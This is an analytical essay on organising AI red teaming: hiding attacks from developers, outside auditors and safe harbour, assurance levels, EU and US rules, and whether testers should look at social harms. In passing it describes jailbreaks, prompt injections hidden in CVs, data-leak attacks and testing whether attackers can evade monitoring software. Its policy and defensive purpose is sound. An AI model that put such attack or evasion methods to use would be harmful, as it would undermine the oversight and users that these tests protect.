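A red team can test a repair better if it hides some of its successful attacks from the developers until the repair is finished. Developers who see a prompt that works can train the model to refuse it, but the model may still comply with a close variant. Suppose a red team finds 40 prompts that defeat a safeguard, gives the developers 20 and keeps the rest. After retraining, none of the first 20 works, but 14 of the others still do. The developers have repaired the examples and left most of the fault. If the red team had shared all 40, repeating the test would have made the repair look complete. The two groups therefore have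 to stay separate until the testers have set some attacks aside, and those attacks have to stay secret until after the repair.

Once a model is part of a live service, it often has defenders, such as staff who look for abuse and block accounts, and the European procedure can then be used almost unchanged. Google's red team already compares its own log with what the defenders noticed. An AI company could also let outsiders choose the scenarios, give stuck testers a model with one safeguard removed, or name the person responsible for each repair. However, a voluntary exercise has no authority that can refuse to recognise the test if the company interferes.

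Retraining a model to repair one fault can change its behaviour in areas that the developers never meant to touch, whereas updating one of a bank's servers leaves most of its other systems as they were. The repair may therefore introduce a new fault or bring back an old one, so the attackers have to repeat their earlier attacks on the new version, including those unrelated to the repair.

The European timetable is also too slow for this work. If a bank allows the minimum 12 weeks for the attack and the maximum time for the later steps, it submits its remediation plan 30 weeks after the attack began, not counting the time the authority takes to assess the reports. An AI developer may have replaced the model by then. The developer would have to freeze each version for a few days or weeks while the attackers test it. The attackers would then hand over their findings, and the developer would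 retrain the model for another attack. This cycle requires a clear point at which the attackers stop attacking and start helping, but interviews with practitioners suggest that the two roles often blur in AI companies. Neither Titus and Russell nor the bank regulators have tried such a cycle on AI models, so the case for it rests on analogy.

### Whether closeness makes attackers predictable

Attackers who work with developers every week may come to think like them. They know which safeguards the developers trust and which attacks their colleagues consider far-fetched, and they may stop trying those attacks. The developers also learn the attackers' usual methods and prepare for them. An outside criminal shares none of these habits. The ECB prefers outside testers because of a similar worry about familiarity.

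Supporters of cooperation reply that the order of the phases limits the damage to the attackers' independence. In a European bank test, the attackers don't discuss their plans with the defenders beforehand, and they write up their findings before the two sides meet, so any friendliness that develops afterwards comes too late to soften the report.

This answer works well for a single test but less well for a series, because attackers who have spent weeks studying a bank's defences take that knowledge into the next test. The long gap between tests reduces this problem, as does the rule on external testers, but the delegated regulation's requirements for testers do not oblige a bank to change firms.

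An AI company that attacks its models continuously has no such gap, because its red team would be helping to repair last week's version while attacking this week's. The company could have some attackers help with repairs while others, who have not seen those repairs, attack the next version. It would then need a second group of skilled attackers, which a small company might have to hire from outside.

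## The case for testers from outside the company

People who argue for outside testers seldom want to abolish in-house teams. In *Outsider Oversight*, a study of how other industries arrange their audits, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) accept that internal audits are valuable and object only to relying on them alone.

### Conflict of interest

A company that sells a model usually gains from releasing it early, and it also decides whether the model is safe enough to release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the leading AI developers partly for this reason. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off too soon.

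Companies have sometimes punished or silenced employees who found fault with their products. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked their critiques of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. According to press reports, Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

The best measurements of how independence affects inspectors' findings come from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the firms they audited did. Car owners who can choose their emissions-testing station tend to leave stations that fail cars. Across nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with firms they had audited before.

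None of these studies involved red teams. A red team's findings are harder to soften than an inspector's opinion because an attack either works or doesn't, but a tester who wants to please the company can still try less hard to find problems. The studies are therefore good evidence that payment and familiarity bias testers, though they can't show how large that bias is in AI red teaming.

### Wider knowledge, more people and public trust

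Even a company with no conflict of interest would miss some flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find every critical flaw, especially when customers use a system in settings the developers never considered. Outsiders bring knowledge of other subjects and new ways of looking for flaws, and together they can work faster than one company's staff.

Facial recognition shows why wider knowledge matters. NIST tested the software regularly but for years did not compare error rates between demographic groups. It therefore missed that Asian and African American people could be up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. Gender Shades, a study by outside researchers, had raised the question. NIST did not sell the software, so the gap in its testing came from not asking about demographic differences rather than from a conflict of interest.

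A larger pool of testers matters most after release, when anyone with an account can attack the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in released models. For example, safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and customers could remove them by training a model further through the company's own service. Outsiders can also try one attack on several companies' models and discover a weakness those models share.

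Finally, the public has more reason to believe an outside tester than the company itself. Insurers and customers usually can't repeat a company's internal tests because the company keeps the details private. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to help careful developers sell to cautious buyers, who now struggle to tell which developers are careful.

Companies can also misuse an outsider's reputation. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across all groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had collected images of people's faces.

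### Testers the company hires

Many "external" red teamers are second-party testers. They don't depend on the developer's managers for promotion, but the developer chooses them, pays them and sets their targets. Even if the developer never asks them to change a report it dislikes, it can hire someone else next time.

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation for only one HireVue assessment and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue handled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame the questions in its own "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit on such terms may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself.

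They would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditors, or a central fund to pay them. An oversight board could also discipline auditors and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit. In the European bank tests, the authority has some control over who does the testing, since it can veto the bank's choice.

Requiring companies to change testers regularly is less clearly a good idea. New testers may notice what their predecessors had stopped seeing, but they also have to learn the system from scratch. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on rotation.

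Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. Other professions often limit a single client's share to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. That limit may be hard to meet in a field with so few large developers, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it may have to be higher. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

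### Safe harbour for testers without a contract

Independent testers can avoid the problems of a contract by opening an ordinary account, but then the developer's terms of service apply to them. In 2024, the major developers' terms prohibited much of what a red teamer does, such as getting past safeguards or making a model produce hate speech. The developer could close the account without explanation or appeal, or sue the tester.

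Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, costing him hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. Its terms stated that if users knowingly infringed intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

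Such terms affect research even when companies don't enforce them. Some researchers choose milder attacks, tell only close contacts what they found, or concentrate on models they can download and run without an account. This evidence comes from the authors' conversations with colleagues who did the research anyway. The authors acknowledge that they can't estimate how much research the terms have prevented, because their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start.

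They ask companies for two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its published rules for disclosing flaws. In the United States, the company would agree not to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or the copyright law that bans breaking digital locks, against these researchers. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. The company could not be the only judge of whether they had acted in good faith.

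The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could keep control of access but offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

The legal protection would depend on what people did, so someone who used a flaw for fraud would lose it. It would also leave criminal law unchanged. Both limits address a worry companies might have, that criminals would pose as researchers.

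By March 2024, companies had granted only part of this. Their safe harbours mostly covered traditional security faults, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI had extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking developers and lawmakers for safe harbours. They wanted auditors to be covered too, since a company might sue if a bad report lowered its share price. They also warned against protecting auditors and developers so thoroughly that nobody would be liable for a disaster.

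### What an auditor could conclude

An outsider's approval means little unless readers know how much the outsider saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how confident an auditor can be. The audits they propose include red teaming but also cover documents, staff interviews, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions.

Some advocates of outside testing want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. An auditor might test a company's public chatbot and find it safe, but miss the larger risk from a more capable model that employees use with fewer safeguards.

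| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
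| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the models' internal workings, plus records and staff interviews | The auditor repeated the company's tests with the same results, and the company followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no secret training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
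| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the upper levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception. At the fourth level, red teams would also attack the tools the auditors use to check the company.

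The authors call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and say one of the first examples is a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluation group. They recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, but the authors thought that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. The cost figures are also rough estimates.

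Audits would have to be funded by someone other than the audited company only at the third level and above. At the levels available now, auditors could therefore have the same financial conflict as any other hired tester, although AAL-2 adds safeguards such as waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which could cause serious harm across society. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. The systemic risks they must assess always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and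 harmful manipulation.

The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or let it control their conclusions. This is stricter than requiring them to come from outside, and a firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet it. The company must also give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice.

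Under one of the two exceptions, a company needs no outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. A smaller or cheaper version is more likely to qualify than a new flagship, which usually scores higher. However, the company makes the comparison itself, and the reference model can be an older one that no outsider has tested.

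The other exception applies when a company searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is one acceptable kind of search. The company can then go ahead, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. They may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. These commitments give evaluators much of what the safe harbour campaign asked for, but they cover only those a company selects under its published criteria, not an ordinary user who finds a jailbreak.

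Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body, could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. A recent amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but left that date unchanged. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it.

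American law requires less. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risks from models they use only internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. They also found that the 12 frameworks they studied contained many vague promises and very little independent oversight. A company whose framework promises little can therefore comply without doing much.

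The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested some models before release in pilot projects with developers. Outside assessment was still voluntary when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They suggested that governments start by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, but acknowledged that this would not cover developers with no government customers.

### Secrecy, scarcity, cost and agendas

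Companies fear leaks, because an outsider who learns how to defeat a safeguard or gets access to a model's internal parameters is one more person a thief could target. Supporters of outside testing reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and prospective buyers. Testers can work on the company's premises, use monitored laptops and sign agreements with penalties for disclosure.

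Software can also let evaluators test a model without copying it or revealing their tests to the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models outside live products. The reply is therefore more convincing for interviews and ordinary testing than for deep access to the largest models.

Expertise is scarcer than the rules might suggest. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that supervises the most advanced models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". interface, a European think tank, proposes making outside assessment the default anyway, with an exemption only if a four-week search for an evaluator fails. New firms would then know there was a market for their work. The code's second exception is close to this proposal.

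Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics and letting specialists from several organisations work under one lead auditor. But many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies, so stricter conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool of auditors further. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the audited company from leading the audit but let them help if they disclose their holdings.

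Even a million-dollar audit is a minor expense for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but it could be a large one for a start-up. If auditing stays voluntary, careful companies will pay a cost that careless rivals avoid, which is an argument for making it compulsory, at least for the most advanced developers.

Outsiders have interests too. An academic may prefer a novel attack to a common one, and a campaign group may look for evidence that supports its cause. Firms that sell audits would profit from a law requiring them. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models.

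The paper proposes that testers disclose their funding and, where possible, publish their questions and standards of success before they begin. The company could correct factual errors, and the final record would include its objections. Using several kinds of tester would also help, since a university and an insurer are unlikely to share the same bias. A company that suspects a red team of exaggerating can run the reported attack itself to see whether it works, but the two sides might still disagree about how much harm it could do.

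## The case for a narrow technical mandate

Supporters of a narrow mandate want red teams to concentrate on whether attacks work, because people can agree on that even when they disagree about how much harm an attack could do. The team would look for leaks, jailbreaks and cases where a model helps with weapons or hacking, while other people dealt with bias, political persuasion and damage to public institutions.

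### Findings that others can check

The developers of the benefits agency's chatbot can reproduce the payslip attack themselves. The chatbot's answers vary, so the attack may work only seven times in ten, but the red team and the developers can both measure how often it succeeds. The developers can decide to fix it before a leak that works once in a thousand tries, and measure the success rate again after the fix.

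Such figures also help a buyer compare products. *Security methods, safety goals* (Leal, 2025) describes a test of 24 models set up as company chatbots with identical safeguards. Prompt injections succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from a few per cent to well over 60 per cent.

A charge of unfairness is harder to settle. Suppose the agency's chatbot also flags claims for a caseworker to check. Of 1,000 claims from recent immigrants, 100 contain mistakes, as do 50 of 1,000 claims from other residents. The chatbot flags exactly these 150. The developers call it fair because it flags no correct claims. A tester objects that immigrants' claims are checked twice as often, at 10 per cent against 5, which the tester considers unfair. Repeating the test would not settle the dispute, because they agree on the numbers but define fairness differently.

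*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, published by the research institute Data & Society, also uses fairness as its example of a goal that red teaming handles badly. They find that red teaming works better when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw. At that year's DEF CON event, for example, one challenge was to get a model to reveal a credit card number. It drew more than 2,000 submissions, and over 1,000 of them succeeded.

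Friedler and colleagues want developers and governments to combine red teaming with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation, because they think those methods are better at finding social harms. Their brief therefore supports limiting a red team's responsibilities without limiting the developer's.

The DEF CON challenges also show that the argument from verifiability does not exclude every social harm. One challenge was to get a model to say that people of a certain group are less "valuable" than others, and judges could score the attempts. The benefits agency could likewise decide before testing that the rate at which its chatbot wrongly turns people away must not differ between groups by more than two percentage points. The argument excludes only harm that nobody has defined. But defining harms in advance limits what testers can find. Friedler and colleagues note that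 because the organisers had already fixed the challenges, participants could not discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, and some doubted that the event was red teaming at all.

### Testing a product against its own rules

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) propose a research programme that favours checkable findings. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. They want researchers to prioritise tests against "clear product safety specifications", which set out what a particular product must and must not do, over "abstract social biases or ethical principles".

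They argue that no single definition of harmful behaviour suits every product. A tool for novelists might reasonably write a scene that a maths tutor for children should refuse. A red team that has the product's specification knows what would count as a breach and how to measure it. The result usually won't be a plain yes or no, and Wang and colleagues point to researchers who now grade replies against a rubric instead of searching them for keywords. Saying that "it works or it doesn't" therefore overstates the case for a narrow mandate. The testers need a standard that others accept, but it can have several grades.

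The other half of the programme is a realistic threat model, which describes the attacker's aims, resources and access to the system. Much research on chatbots looks for a single message that defeats the safeguards, but a real user can get past them gradually over a long conversation. Real attackers also can't send unlimited messages to a live product, because the company may ban them.

Wang and colleagues would limit the harms that red teams study, but they want the teams to attack the whole product, since a safe model can become dangerous once developers connect it to a payment system. They also want each team to test whether it can carry out a harmful task without alerting the software that monitors users.

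The roadmap's weak point is that the company usually writes the specification. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may profit from an addictive product even if it is unhealthy for vulnerable users. If the company has no rule against addictiveness, testers who look only for breaches of the specification would not report it. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask testers to look for harms beyond the specification. For example, if a company never wrote a clear policy on hate speech, its product may refuse some of it and amplify the rest.

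With that addition, the roadmap is more an order of priorities than a ban on social subjects. In its summary, Scale AI accepts that preventing biased outputs matters but sees greater risks in systems that people can exploit to manipulate users, leak data or commit fraud. Wang and colleagues also concede that their method may miss risks to society as a whole. They write that researchers who want to study those risks should openly choose an ethical standard and test against it, though they caution that people do not agree on such standards.

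### Scarce skill and severe harm

A skilled attacker who spends a week interviewing caseworkers loses a week of attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that investment in AI safety is tiny compared with spending on more capable models, and conclude that red teams should choose work that leads to cheap, effective repairs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly recommends that teams rank risks by threat model, using profiles of likely attackers that they update as new intelligence arrives. Security engineers also seldom have training in interviews or surveys, so a broad mandate could produce poor social research as well as fewer attacks.

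Supporters of a narrow mandate add that some harms are much worse than others. Wang and colleagues suggest that one set of bioweapon instructions may matter more than a hundred minor breaches of policy. A team with a long list of harms may fill its report with the minor ones, which are easier to provoke. Readers can't tell this from the success rate, which also depends on how many failed attacks the team counts. In Wang and colleagues' example, a team that finds one jailbreak and stops reports a success rate of 100 per cent. If it also tries 99 attacks that fail, the rate drops to 1 per cent, though the model is just as weak.

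But technical faults are not always the most severe. A small bias in a system that decides millions of claims could hurt more people than a rare data leak. The most serious technical risks are also among the hardest to verify. A red team can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so it gives them a safer task and estimates the danger from the result. Wang and colleagues advise testers who use such substitutes to allow for a larger gap between the test and reality.

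In November 2026, government testers were still working out how to measure uplift, the help a model gives someone with a task beyond what they could do without it. That month, the US centre that assesses AI models requested public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A mandate limited to weapons and hacking can therefore still lead to arguments about measurement, even though everyone agrees that a working weapon would be a disaster.

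### Keeping political judgements away from security staff

A tester who calls a chatbot's answers about immigration "bad for democracy" needs a view of what democracy requires, and security engineers have no special authority on that subject. Wang and colleagues describe the handling of controversial politics and misinformation as "an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem for model developers". A red team that takes sides may also lose the trust of people who disagree with it, giving them a reason to dismiss its reports on leaks and weapons. This risk is greater for government testers, because their verdict on a model's political answers can look like censorship.

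Britain moved towards a narrower mandate on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

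Ten days later, a written ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), came closer to the argument about political judgement. Ministers said the institute's work does not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) assigned bias to two other efforts in the department: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and work on the responsible adoption of AI. The institute would still consider whether models might become dangerous without a malicious user.

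Ministers and critics disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told reporters that the government had earlier promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute. He objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that ministers had now "explicitly cut out" bias.

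The United States followed in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" that others had imposed in the name of national security. The centre would focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

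The same statement gave the centre some openly political work. The centre was to look for "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A tester who searches a Chinese model for foreign influence has to decide which answers are propaganda, which is much the same kind of judgement that a narrow mandate should spare security staff.

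### The American and European lists in late 2026

By November 2026 the American centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed the same demonstrable risks. In March, NIST (2026) had described the centre's security work as assessing models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities. The centre also ran general tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics.

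The White House also chose a narrow subject. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check where officials had drawn its limits.

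A short list of technical risks did not keep politics away from the centre either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the government might change or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought closer ties could bring it more money and influence. If the critics are right, political pressure can affect findings about weapons and hacking as well as bias.

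The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies always to assess four specified risks, from weapons of mass destruction to harmful manipulation, and then to identify any other systemic risks their model poses, as CSET explains. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, lists the fields they have to consider: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, with harm to democratic processes as one example. For each risk they identify, companies have to write scenarios that describe how the harm could come about. This partly meets the objection that social harms are too vague to test, because a scenario gives testers something definite to look for. But the company makes the first decision about which further risks to include.

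### OpenAI and persuasion

Private companies draw up such lists too. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of ability, which it would grade from "low" to "critical": cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI cut the number to three and dropped persuasion.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle the risk of persuasion in other ways. It would restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, continue to investigate misuse, and rely on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, or as a matter for its usage rules.

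The new framework's criteria help explain the decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. These criteria combine the arguments from verifiability and severity. Persuasion fits them awkwardly because, although researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion, it is much harder to tell whether millions of conversations changed an election, and the damage may build up slowly.

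A ban on campaign use restricts what customers may do, and an investigation may catch those who disobey, but neither measures how persuasive a new model is before its release, as a tracked category would. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, opposes removing persuasion from the tracked categories. It also criticises the wider policy of preparing only for dangers that can be described in detail, especially when models act on their own.

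The European code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, even if their own frameworks omit it. European officials and OpenAI both wanted a short list of serious dangers but reached different conclusions about a closely related subject. Security expertise could not have settled that difference, because it depends on how much weight people give to gradual, hard-to-measure harms.

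### The people a narrow list leaves out

The main objection to a narrow mandate is that whoever writes the list decides in advance which victims count. The benefits agency's narrow team would report the leaks but not the wrongly refused immigrant, and managers might take a clean report as permission to launch. Leal warns that companies that call the work "security" tend to staff and measure it that way, and may neglect biased treatment and deceptive persuasion. But Leal also describes the opposite failure, in which a company produces impressive safety documents and then loses control of its chatbot to the first competent attacker.

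Defenders of a narrow mandate reply that other methods can serve these victims better, even if a red team could detect some of the harm. A statistician can compare thousands of real decisions, and a tenants' charity may know people who gave up after one wrong answer. Residents can say in a public consultation what they would consider fair, which no attack on the chatbot will reveal. Friedler and colleagues recommend something similar, but they want the other methods used alongside the red team, not merely available.

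The reply therefore depends on someone else examining the excluded harms. After the British announcement, Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had removed from the institute's remit. Kyle named two efforts that would deal with bias, but did not promise that either would test new models or work with AI companies as the institute does. An organisation that narrows its red team's mandate can answer the objection more fully by naming who will examine the excluded harms and giving them the access they need. The benefits agency, for example, could hire a university group to run the paired enquiries before launch, and require its own managers to read the results alongside the red team's report.

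## The case for including societal and structural harms

People who want a broad mandate doubt that a red team can tell a company whether its system is safe to use while ignoring societal and structural harms, because much of the damage AI does happens without an attacker. Naming someone else to study those harms would not satisfy them.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, describe the case of Jake Moffatt, who booked flights in November 2022 after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. A red team looking only for ways to trick the chatbot would have had no reason to ask an ordinary question like Moffatt's.

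An AI system can harm many people at once without an attack. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) separates "vulnerabilities", which adversaries can exploit, from "side effects", which the designers did not foresee. Its example of a side effect is a recommendation system that makes its users addicted, which can happen even when each recommendation looks harmless.

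Some security specialists reply that looking for such effects isn't red teaming. Defenders of a broad mandate point to historical precedents in which people were assigned to challenge a decision or a belief. The medieval Catholic Church appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against candidates for sainthood, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues recall in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge its prevailing assumptions. Van Riper's job in Millennium Challenge was likewise to test a theory of war.

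Singh and colleagues sort established red-teaming methods into three families. In alternative analysis, someone builds the best case against the accepted view. In a simulation, people act out an attack, or assume that a plan has failed and work out why. The third family, probing for weaknesses, includes prompting a chatbot. The researchers found that people who test for deliberate attacks pay more attention to methods such as simulation than people who study harm to ordinary users do. The reverse would make more sense, because harm to ordinary users is often harder to see in a transcript.

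The history of red teaming resolves the complaint about the name, but it doesn't show that a team skilled at jailbreaks would also be good at challenging a company's plans.

A narrow list also rests on value judgements, since whoever writes it chooses whose harm counts. The list then shapes what testers notice. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people with a list of known problems tend to fall back on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look further. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and concluded that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Interviews like these can't establish how many harms testers miss.

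### Red teaming the whole system

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) offer the most detailed plan for a broad mandate. They object that AI companies mostly test what they have already built, when a red team could have questioned the idea beforehand. They propose both model-level red teaming, which attacks the model itself, and system-level red teaming, which follows a product through seven stages from inception to retirement.

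Suppose an employer wants an AI tool to score job applications. At inception, a system-level red team would ask whether the employer needs AI for this at all, whom the tool might hurt and what it must never do. At the design stage, it would ask whether recruiters will stop reading applications with low scores. It would then check whether the training data leaves out some kinds of applicant. During development, it would check whether someone could tamper with the third-party software that the developers use. At deployment, it would ask what happens if the tool fails on the day of a deadline. During maintenance, it would find out whether anyone would notice if the scores became less accurate or less fair. When the employer retires the tool, the team would ask what happens to the stored applications.

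The model-level team would hide instructions in CVs and look for unusual applications that confuse the model. For this work, Majumdar and colleagues borrow from an interview study that sorted attacks on language models into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They also want the communities that use a system to help define harm at this level.

They make six recommendations:

- Study how the parts of a system interact, since several AI agents may together do something that none would do alone.
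- Combine red teaming with ordinary testing, and cover both first-order effects, such as a biased answer, and second-order effects, such as changes in people's behaviour or in the workforce.
- Set up a shared system for reporting flaws, with a safe harbour for testers, so that reports reach everyone whose model may have the same fault.
- Let findings about the model prompt a new look at the whole system, and the reverse.
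- Write threat models that include social risks and risks that arise from interactions.
- Keep watching for changes in behaviour after release.

Someone who favours a narrow mandate could accept most of this list. Wang and colleagues, for example, also want red teams to attack whole products. The disagreement is about second-order effects and whether a red team should be allowed to ask if a product should exist. Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of their plan. They acknowledge that methods from computer security may not carry over to AI and that organisations would need new tools and closer cooperation between departments.

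### Who judges, and on what terms

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research are less concerned with the list of harms than with who writes it and who does the testing. They compare red teaming with content moderation on social media. Platforms first relied on their own engineers and other employees to moderate content, sometimes by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". These employees often underestimated harms to women, marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. AI companies could repeat the mistake if their own staff decide in private what counts as harm.

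Working conditions also affect what testers find. Employees may not be able to refuse a task or speak publicly about it, and outsourced workers usually have less job security. Singh and colleagues describe crowdworkers on an Anthropic project who reused a single template, asking for an insult for one group after another, to finish more tasks and earn more. A company that rewards speed will collect many examples of one harm and few examples of harms that take time to find.

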